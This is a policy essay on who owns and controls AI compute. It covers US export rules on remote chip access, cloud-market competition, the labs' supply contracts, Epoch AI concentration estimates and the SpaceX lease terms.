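The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, not the central banks' BIS) released a rule against this. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau's press release (2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

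It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the site gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 15,832 units. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, exceed the limit.

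This threshold is low, because 758 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered a report under Biden's order.

The duties fall on several businesses. A company that sells servers to a Malaysian cloud provider has to find out how the provider screens its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns them. If the provider refuses to answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. The provider also has duties, even if it bought the servers second-hand, because later renting them to a Chinese company counts as a new transfer that may need a licence. It has to look beyond its direct customers too, because if it rents to a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese one, the Chinese firm's access counts.

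Cloud providers that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The firm adds that existing offtake contracts may not give providers the information they need. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent compute there.

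The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill has passed only the House of Representatives.

### Whether small clouds are harder to supervise

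The rule counts computing power at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres that share work as a unit. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated clouds, 14,000 in all, without any of the clouds needing a licence. If it instead asked one large cloud for 14,000 chips across a linked network, that cloud would be far over the limit and would have all the records.

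Large clouds have difficulties too, because they have many more customers and may have to track one company's use across linked sites in several countries. The warning signs in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) include resellers who hide their customers, which one might associate with small operators, but also capacity pooled across several campuses, which is more typical of large ones.

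On the arithmetic alone, large clouds are better placed to spot a customer who splits work across providers, but I don't have evidence to confirm this.

In the weeks around the rule's release, much of the pressure on small clouds came from Nvidia and the companies that resell its chips. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's sales staff verbally told cloud companies that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China, according to a Financial Times account relayed in TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Nvidia also cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half. Although the law doesn't ban neoclouds from serving Chinese customers, sellers of Nvidia chips told them after the rule came out to drop those customers altogether if they wanted more chips, according to a CNBC report cited in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against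 serving Chinese firms*.

### Is chip production the real chokepoint?

If one supplier can discipline neoclouds worldwide, a regulator may not need ownership of compute to be concentrated. It could supervise hundreds of chip owners through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Neoclouds may well multiply, depending on how easily they can borrow, but on this view their number would hardly affect oversight.

Heim and colleagues reply that controls on chips are blunt. A seller has little control over a chip after selling it, whereas a cloud company can see who is currently using it and close a single account. Recent history supports them, because years of export controls on chips left open the option of renting them. Smuggling also weakens chip controls. US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard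 USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

Nvidia also has less leverage over companies that can largely do without its chips, such as Google, which has its own TPUs. A regulator therefore probably needs oversight at both the chip and cloud levels. But oversight at the cloud level requires identifiable owners with good records, and 50 competent cloud companies might meet that requirement as well as five.

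### Does oversight strengthen the firms that carry it out?

A company that has to inspect its customers learns about them and gains a respectable reason to turn them away. The FTC found that cloud companies could already see some of the sales figures of labs they compete with. Nvidia now requires neoclouds to provide customer lists before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The lists help Nvidia comply with the law and also give it a good deal of information about its market.

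Compliance costs may also favour big firms. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only providers of very large-scale compute and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But a limit of 758 H100s applies to much smaller companies, and legal fees that are negligible for Amazon could matter to them.

Some rules favour American companies directly. The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence that an Amazon data centre in Malaysia does not need. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which no one enforced,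 would have let approved companies build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Dealing with a few trusted firms is convenient for officials and profitable for those firms.

Defenders can answer that better design would remove some of this advantage. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to use mostly information they already collect for billing, and hope future "confidential computing" services will let a lab prove facts about its work without revealing the rest. A regulator could also bar a cloud company's sales staff from seeing the compliance files. These measures would limit what an owner learns but would not reduce the cost to small cloud companies.

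### Can five companies capture their regulator?

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they supervise. An agency that got most of its data and technical advice from five cloud providers would run this risk. It would also struggle to punish any of them severely, because shutting down a provider that hospitals depend on would hurt the hospitals first.

The usual reply is that outsiders can watch five relationships more easily than five hundred, and that the agency could check a cloud's reports against Nvidia's sales records and the site's electricity use. The monthly reports under the November rule, which list the buyer, product, quantity and destination, already resemble a small part of the chip register that Sastry and colleagues discussed.

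Oversight may also work better with more than one supervisor. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that several overlapping authorities can manage a shared resource better than a single centre. Her evidence came from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where users could often watch one another. AI labs guard their secrets, so her finding may apply only partly to them. Still, if Malaysia collects its own figures on chips and power, the US government's figures would be easier to check.

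### Weighing the two concerns

The fear of concentrated power and the case for easier oversight are compatible, because both rest on an owner's ability to cut customers off. A cloud company that can suspend Larch on the government's orders can also suspend it for being a competitor. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of their own approach. Having fewer owners would also mean that a head of state who tried to use AI to seize power would need to command fewer companies.

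Weighing the benefit against the danger would require measuring how much oversight improves as the number of owners falls. Investigators could pose as customers with hidden Chinese owners, apply to large and small cloud providers, and compare how often each group detected the hidden ownership. They could also compare the chips Nvidia sold with the chips cloud providers reported, and calculate compliance costs per chip for companies of different sizes. To measure the danger, they would need a record of the customers that compute owners turned away, the owners' reasons, and how often an independent reviewer overturned the decision.

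If small clouds caught nearly as many false customers as large ones, concentration would add little to safety and the critics' objections would count for more. If they caught far fewer, a government would have to decide how much private power to accept in exchange for better detection, or pay to improve the small clouds' checks. The first useful figures may come after the February 2027 deadline, when the Commerce Department will know which clouds applied for licences and can start looking for those that should have applied but didn't.

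## The case that scale is efficient and competition is working

Both concerns depend on a few large owners having a lot of power over everyone else. The hyperscalers deny that they have this power, and some economists agree. They argue that compute has few owners because large owners can supply it more cheaply, and that these owners compete too hard for any of them to mistreat its customers.

### Why big owners have lower costs

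Some of a cloud company's costs hardly depend on how many customers it has. It needs software to assign jobs to chips, engineers to maintain that software and, increasingly, its own chip designs. A company that spends $1 billion on a design has to recover $10,000 per chip if it makes 100,000 chips, but only $500 if it makes 2 million. Large buyers can also negotiate discounts on other companies' chips and on electricity.

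The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which thinks the cloud market works badly, accepts that larger providers have lower average costs, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. But it also concludes that the cost of building data centres discourages entry, because a newcomer could not easily recover the money.

A less obvious saving comes from pooling customers who are busy on different days. Suppose a company needs 100 chips on most days, but on one day in ten, at random, it needs 500 to retrain a model. With its own hardware it must buy 500 chips, and on average it will use 28% of them. A cloud company with 100 such customers would expect about ten of them to be busy on any given day, and would very rarely see more than 18. It can manage with 17,200 chips instead of 50,000 and fall short on only about one day in 200. Clouds of other sizes, held to roughly the same standard,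 compare like this:

| Customers sharing the chips | Chips needed per customer | Average share in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 28% |
| 10 | 260 | 54% |
| 100 | 172 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 93% |

Most of the saving from pooling comes from the first increases in the pool's size, so pooling is a good reason to rent compute but a weak reason to have only five large owners. It also stops helping when all customers need capacity at once, as in a chip shortage. The largest labs barely take part because they rent huge blocks of capacity for years. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so it pools its own workloads.

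Big owners can often borrow more cheaply too. But lenders offer lower rates to companies with large profits and modest debts, and companies that own a lot of chips don't always have both. In November 2026 Oracle paid between 7% and 8.5% on $10 billion of new debt, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*.

### Rivalry among the giants

Low costs help customers only if the owner has to pass the savings on. The fullest argument that cloud companies have to do this is *Clouded Judgment* (2026), by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group generally sceptical of antitrust intervention. The paper argues that a market with few sellers can still be competitive if an owner who raised prices or let quality slip would lose business to the others.

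The hyperscalers' spending fits this view. They were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026, presumably in part because each fears losing any customer it cannot serve. A company with no serious rivals would be expected to build slowly and charge high prices.

ICLE also cites quality-adjusted price indexes by David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel. The prices of Amazon's computing, database and storage services fell between 2009 and 2016, and they fell faster after 2014, once Microsoft and Google had grown large enough to compete. Amazon's share of the world cloud market fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026, while Microsoft reached 21% and Google 14%, and neoclouds have about 5%.

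The price indexes end well before the AI boom, and ICLE concedes that list prices for some services have changed little since the mid-2010s. ITPro also reports that Amazon raised prices for customers who book AI chips in advance. The market share figures are more current, but they cover all cloud services, most of which are unrelated to training AI models.

Economists also disagree about how easily customers can leave. In a 2026 survey of 753 people who make decisions about cloud services, 83% ran a meaningful amount of work on Amazon's cloud and 79% on Microsoft's, so at least 62% used both. But the CMA found that only about 1% of customers switch provider in a year, and in July 2025 it concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power in Britain. ICLE replies that providers compete for new work, even if old work stays where it is. That argument is fairly persuasive for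 AI, because so much of the work is new.

The two companies rejected the CMA's conclusion. Microsoft said the industry had "never been so dynamic and competitive", and Amazon said the report "disregards clear evidence of robust competition". They objected again in June 2026, when the European Commission proposed to treat their clouds as "gatekeepers", a legal status that carries extra duties. According to Euronext's *EU targets Amazon Microsoft cloud units Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, Amazon said the Commission had disregarded the range of services on offer, and Microsoft complained that it was ignoring Google's growing power. Microsoft's complaint is decent evidence of rivalry, though Microsoft also stood to benefit from shifting the regulator's attention to a competitor.

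The hyperscalers also compete with Nvidia. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design AI chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). Google's chips are the main reason it held more compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while Microsoft's and Meta's programmes produce far fewer chips. This competition does not extend to manufacturing, because TSMC makes both Google's and Nvidia's chips.

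### How the labs added suppliers

The labs' own contracts are better evidence than surveys of ordinary cloud customers. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft alone. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that it had replaced its exclusive claim on OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined (Microsoft, 2025). That October, Microsoft gave up this right too, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (OpenAI, 2025).

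Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) explains why ending exclusivity suited both companies. OpenAI had already committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure and wanted much more, well beyond what Microsoft would want on its own balance sheet. Exclusivity may have ended because OpenAI's plans carried more risk than Microsoft would accept, not because a competitor offered a lower price.

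By then OpenAI also had a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle. In February 2026 it added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion agreement with Amazon (OpenAI, 2026) and promised to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions. In April, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Smaller suppliers have since joined, including TensorWave, which agreed in November to provide 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

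Nearly all of the money OpenAI has committed still goes to hyperscalers. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at about $730 billion in early December 2026, though many of the amounts are ceilings. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for $688 billion, or 94%. On these figures, OpenAI has mostly moved from relying on one hyperscaler to relying on three.

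Anthropic has spread its contracts more widely. In October 2025 it arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs while keeping Amazon as its "primary training partner", according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). By November 2026 its commitments came to $895 billion, about $214 billion of which depended on conditions or on rights to cancel, as Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports from an amended filing. These are the largest contracts, with the exit terms that Tom's Hardware lists:

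| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
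| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, mainly if Lambda cannot secure a site |

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic wrote software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This removes some of the lock-in that FTC staff worried about and makes the other chipmakers real competitors to Nvidia. The contracts in this table come to about $280 billion for Google's TPUs and about $250 billion for Nvidia chips.

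### Bargaining in a shortage

A second supplier is most useful if it has chips to spare. Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic had many suppliers, but in the third quarter of 2026 customer demand exceeded its contracted capacity, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

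Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) argues that a shortage of compute lets its owners dictate terms. At the time, about 80% of Anthropic's commitments were take-or-pay or impossible to cancel. Anthropic owes Google $121 billion regardless, so it cannot credibly threaten to take that business elsewhere before 2033.

But rigid terms can also protect the lab. Broadcom cannot cancel its leases unless Anthropic defaults. SpaceX, which has a competing lab, will be able to end its contract with 90 days' notice, so the contract that is easiest for Anthropic to leave is also among its least secure. Several long contracts therefore protect a lab better against being cut off by a supplier than against high prices. Young labs have neither protection because they cannot commit $40 billion to a supplier.

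Anthropic also depends on its suppliers to sell its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic warns in its filing that the three companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

Defenders can answer that these links give the owners little control. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 12% and comes with no votes, board seat or board observer. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and hire other companies to provide the buildings and power, so that it depends less on suppliers that compete with it.

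The owners depend on the labs, too. OpenAI's contracts could make up about 45% of Oracle's order backlog and about 37% of Microsoft's. On 4 December 2026, Oracle's shares fell 9.4% after a report that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below plan. If the labs buy less than expected, the shortage could turn into a surplus. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers are counting on the same few customers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. A surplus would immediately help labs with short contracts, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon its minimum until 2036.

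### What Nadella thinks is concentrated

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned about concentration in an essay posted on X on 14 June 2026, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". It drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. Nadella fears that businesses will hand their expertise, and with it their profits, to "a few models that eat everything they see". He compares this to the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial regions and says the public would not tolerate it. He proposes that each business keep its own tests, training environments and store of knowledge, so that it can change models without losing what its systems have learned.

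Nadella does not say that compute is concentrated. The full text, which appears in TMTPost's *纳德拉提出“人力资本”与“Token资本”*, never mentions who owns data centres or clouds, and it uses the word "compute" only once, in a remark that without human direction "you have compute running in circles". Nadella wants businesses to be able to replace their model, but he does not ask whether they could switch cloud providers. The tests, training environments and stored knowledge he recommends all require computing capacity, which Microsoft rents out.

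unhypedai, in *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable*, accepts Nadella's warning but points out that Microsoft has a strong interest in preventing a few labs from capturing most of the value of AI. Ojha, in *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, thinks Nadella is probably right anyway. Leo Fan, founder of the computing company Cysic, thinks the public debate is about the wrong layer. He says in Miami Herald's *A new AI bottleneck is starting to worry investors* that "the risk was never five model companies" but a layer of compute that only five companies can afford to build. The article agrees with Fan, because competing labs catch up with one another within months while data centres take years to build. Nadella may still be right that labs will absorb other companies' expertise, but his essay gives no reason to think that concentrated ownership of compute is safe.

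### Prices and political power

Critics dispute even the claim that competition keeps prices down. Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* accuses Amazon and Microsoft of locking in European customers and overcharging them. But if the defenders are right about prices, competition would also limit some kinds of private power. A hospital that fell out with one cloud company could put its next system on another, and a politician who wanted to cut off an opponent would need several companies to cooperate.

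Competition limits the owners' power much less where they want the same thing. Amazon and Microsoft compete for customers, yet both opposed the EU's plan to regulate them. They can also both favor cheap electricity or quick planning permission without conspiring. A ministry in Warsaw that switches among the three American cloud providers is still exposed to the US government, which can give orders to all of them.

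ICLE treats that dependence as a separate problem. European providers' share of their home market fell from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. ICLE accepts that this might justify an industrial policy, but not that dependence on foreign companies proves competition has failed. This is a reasonable objection to using competition law to reduce dependence, but it also means that evidence of competition cannot settle the worry about political power.

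Defenders could also argue that breaking up the hyperscalers would not resolve the governance concern. Twenty American cloud companies would have to obey the same federal orders as three, and they could still lobby together through a trade association, as thousands of independent farmers and car dealers do. Customers would lose some of the savings from scale, although the pooling example suggests that this loss would be small if each of the twenty companies were still large.

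## How concentrated compute is, and how far ownership means control

Every argument so far rests on the estimate that five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. The estimate is rougher than it looks, but good enough to use. It is a poor guide to who can decide how the chips are used, because that depends on the contracts between owners and labs.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

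In Epoch AI's series, the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The series stops there because the figures for early 2026 were not yet final.

No hyperscaler publishes a full list of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from chip sales. Nvidia told investors that its largest cloud customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue in 2024 and 2025. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated each company's share, putting Microsoft well ahead with about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI starts from these estimates and checks them against what each company spends. The analysts gave Meta about 11%. If that had still been right in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI that year. Epoch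 AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%.

Hyperscalers' share of chips is larger than their share of revenue because they pay perhaps 5% to 10% less per server than smaller buyers. If they buy a fraction *h* of the chips at a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If they buy half the chips at a 10% discount, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 6% more chips per dollar than average.

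Google's and Amazon's own chips are easier to attribute to an owner. Up to the end of 2025, both companies rented these chips out but did not sell them, so Epoch AI counts each chip as owned by the company that designed it. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

The estimate for CoreWeave is probably the best of these estimates, because the company regularly publishes the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the running chips should have earned $4.93 billion that year at market rents, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

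The ranges for hyperscalers are wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's TPU capacity at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The same article puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. The top of that range is more than Oracle owned. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came from smaller buyers, so smuggling would hardly change the five companies' share.

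Chips also take time to install. The estimates count a chip when its seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running by then, and if it takes six, about 12 million were.

Even Epoch AI does not always use the same number. On its newsletter site, it describes the same rise as going from about 60% to "about two-thirds". "Roughly 70%" seems a fair reading of both accounts.

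Epoch AI's informal test of ownership will be hard to apply to Anthropic. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy about 600,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips during the year. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, enough to put Anthropic ahead of Oracle's 2025 total. But Anthropic's prospectus that autumn described five-year leases of TPUs through Broadcom. The five hyperscalers' share for 2026 will partly depend on whether a company that leases chips directly for most of their useful life is counted as an owner.

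Other evidence about 2026 is mixed. Nvidia's five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, a smaller share than earlier in 2025, and Nvidia said its other customers were growing faster. But some analysts forecast more than 4 million TPUs for 2026, about twice as many as Google received in 2025. Even if about 600,000 go to Anthropic, Google could get far more new TPUs than the year before. The hyperscalers could therefore make up a smaller share of Nvidia's sales and still keep their share of all compute.

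### A concentration index

Competition regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with one company scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal companies scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

For a first estimate, give Google 25% and split the other 46% equally. The five companies then contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150. An equal split understates the index, because squaring gives extra weight to the larger companies. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported Epoch AI's figure for each owner, and these give a slightly higher result:

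| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5.25% | 28 |
| All five | About 14.2 million | 71% | 1,225 |

The remaining 29% of the market adds little to the index. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, with about 4.3%. If no other remaining owner is bigger, they can contribute at most 29 × 4.3, or about 125, so the full index lies between 1,225 and 1,350. The uncertainty in Google's TPU count matters about as much. The five companies would contribute about 1,120 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for TPUs and about 1,290 at the top.

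All of these results are well below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Ferguson kept those guidelines in force when he took over the FTC in 2025, and the previous version, from 2010, set a higher threshold of 2,500. By the standard that American regulators apply to mergers, ownership of AI compute is not highly concentrated. This supports the view that the market is working, and critics who cite the 71% figure should probably acknowledge it.

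The index depends on what one counts as the market, though. A lab looking for chips at the end of 2025 could not rent the half of Google's that served Google's own products, or any of Meta's, because Meta had no cloud business. Excluding those chips, xAI's and the ones in China leaves about 13.7 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft's share rises to 25%, Google and Amazon have 18% each, and the index comes to between 1,340 and 1,530. Even this total overstates what a new customer could rent, since Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their chips themselves, and labs had already reserved much of the rest for years ahead. Nobody has published figures for the capacity that was available to new customers that month, which in a shortage could be close to nothing regardless of the index.

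Regulators also designed the index to predict whether a merger will raise prices. It counts the five companies as independent, although all of them are under the US government's authority. Amazon has also invested in both leading independent labs.

### Who uses the chips

A ranking of users looks quite different from a ranking of owners. In September 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates of the compute that five frontier labs used at the end of 2025:

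| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

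OpenAI owned almost no chips but may have had more compute available than the frontier lab of the company that owned the most. The estimated ranges overlap too much to be sure.

Some rows are more reliable than others. OpenAI published its power capacity, and Epoch AI's second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bills, was 1.64 million, close to the first. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or most of them may have arrived late in the year, but a memo from a competitor is not an ideal source. DeepMind's range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other operations.

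The five labs' figures add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the chips that were running, assuming installation takes three months. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute. If installation takes six months, their share is 51%, so the conclusion is likely but not certain. The rest of the compute probably went to systems that choose adverts and posts, smaller labs, companies running freely downloadable models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

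The labs' share may grow quickly. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their computing power every year, roughly as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. If the world's total triples each year, as it did in 2025, the two labs' share grows by a third annually, reaching 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. It would pass 100% during the sixth year, so at least one of the two growth rates has to change before then.

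Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and thinks the labs may slow down. For the world's compute to quadruple every year as well, spending on it would have to more than double annually, starting from around $1 trillion. But the two labs could change the market without reaching 84%. At 50%, most cloud companies would depend on one or both of them for much of their rental income.

### Why cloud revenue gives another picture

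People who say that the cloud market is concentrated often cite shares of revenue instead of chips, and these put the companies in a different order:

| Company | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 | Share of cloud revenue, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 21% |
| Amazon | 12.5% | 28% |
| Meta | 11% | None |

ICLE uses shares of cloud revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone contribute about 1,420 to a concentration index based on revenue, more than all five hyperscalers contribute to the index based on compute. Measured by revenue, the market is more concentrated, and Amazon has the largest share.

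One reason for the difference is that most cloud revenue comes from storage, databases and ordinary servers, where Amazon had a long head start. Cloud revenue also excludes chips that a company uses itself, such as Meta's 2.25 million H100-equivalents and the TPUs that run Google's search engine. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and re-rents them to a customer, the payment counts as Microsoft's revenue even though someone else owns the chips.

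Synergy Research Group, which Network World also cites, estimates that hyperscale operators have 48% of the world's data-centre capacity of every kind and will have 67% by 2031. About 60% of their present capacity is in data centres they built and own, and the rest is presumably in leased buildings.

The right measure of concentration depends on who is asking. A hospital that wants to store its records in the cloud should look at cloud revenue or, better, at how many providers would bid for its business. Cloud revenue is nearly irrelevant to a lab that needs 100,000 chips next spring. Anyone worried about a lab that could run millions of AI workers needs to know who uses compute, because such a lab may not own any.

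### What an owner can do to a tenant

For governance purposes, a company controls a chip if it can decide what runs on it or stop something from running. An owner that rents out its chips gives up much of its say over what runs on them until the contract ends, but it can still stop a customer's work if the contract allows. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA.

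We can see how this works in SpaceX's contracts, because SpaceX and Anthropic both filed to go public in 2026 and had to describe their agreements to investors. SpaceX competes with both of its big tenants through its Grok models. In February 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*), but three months later SpaceX rented Anthropic a whole data centre.

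SpaceX's own prospectus in May, which Willison (2026) quotes, put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and allowed either side to leave on 90 days' notice. The two companies enlarged the deal several times between then and October. The contract with Google followed in June. These are the terms as they stood in November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) for Anthropic and Verdict's *SpaceX signs $920m monthly cloud deal with Google ahead of IPO* for Google:

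| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | All of Colossus 1 (over 220,000 Nvidia chips) and part of Colossus II | About 110,000 Nvidia chips |
| Monthly fee at full capacity | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Runs until | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Neither side can cancel before | January and March 2027 (two agreements) | End of December 2026 |
| Notice after that | 90 days, by either side | 90 days, by either side |

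These are three-year contracts, but neither tenant has a firm right to its chips for even one year. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the first part of its capacity at the end of April 2027 and the rest at the end of June.

Ninety days is short compared with the time a lab needs to find a replacement. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Tom's Hardware. The SpaceX capacity is also a large part of what Anthropic has. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month, and it will soon owe SpaceX about twice that every month. Anthropic had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could pay for other chips, but only if someone has them to rent.

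In The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, Musk says SpaceX asked for a short lease because it might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". SpaceX is therefore most likely to take the chips back when Anthropic would find them hardest to replace, though Musk also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

Once the fixed period ends, SpaceX could give Anthropic a termination notice and offer to withdraw it in return for a higher rent. With only 90 days left, Anthropic would probably have to negotiate, whereas it could refuse if it had a ten-year contract at a fixed price.

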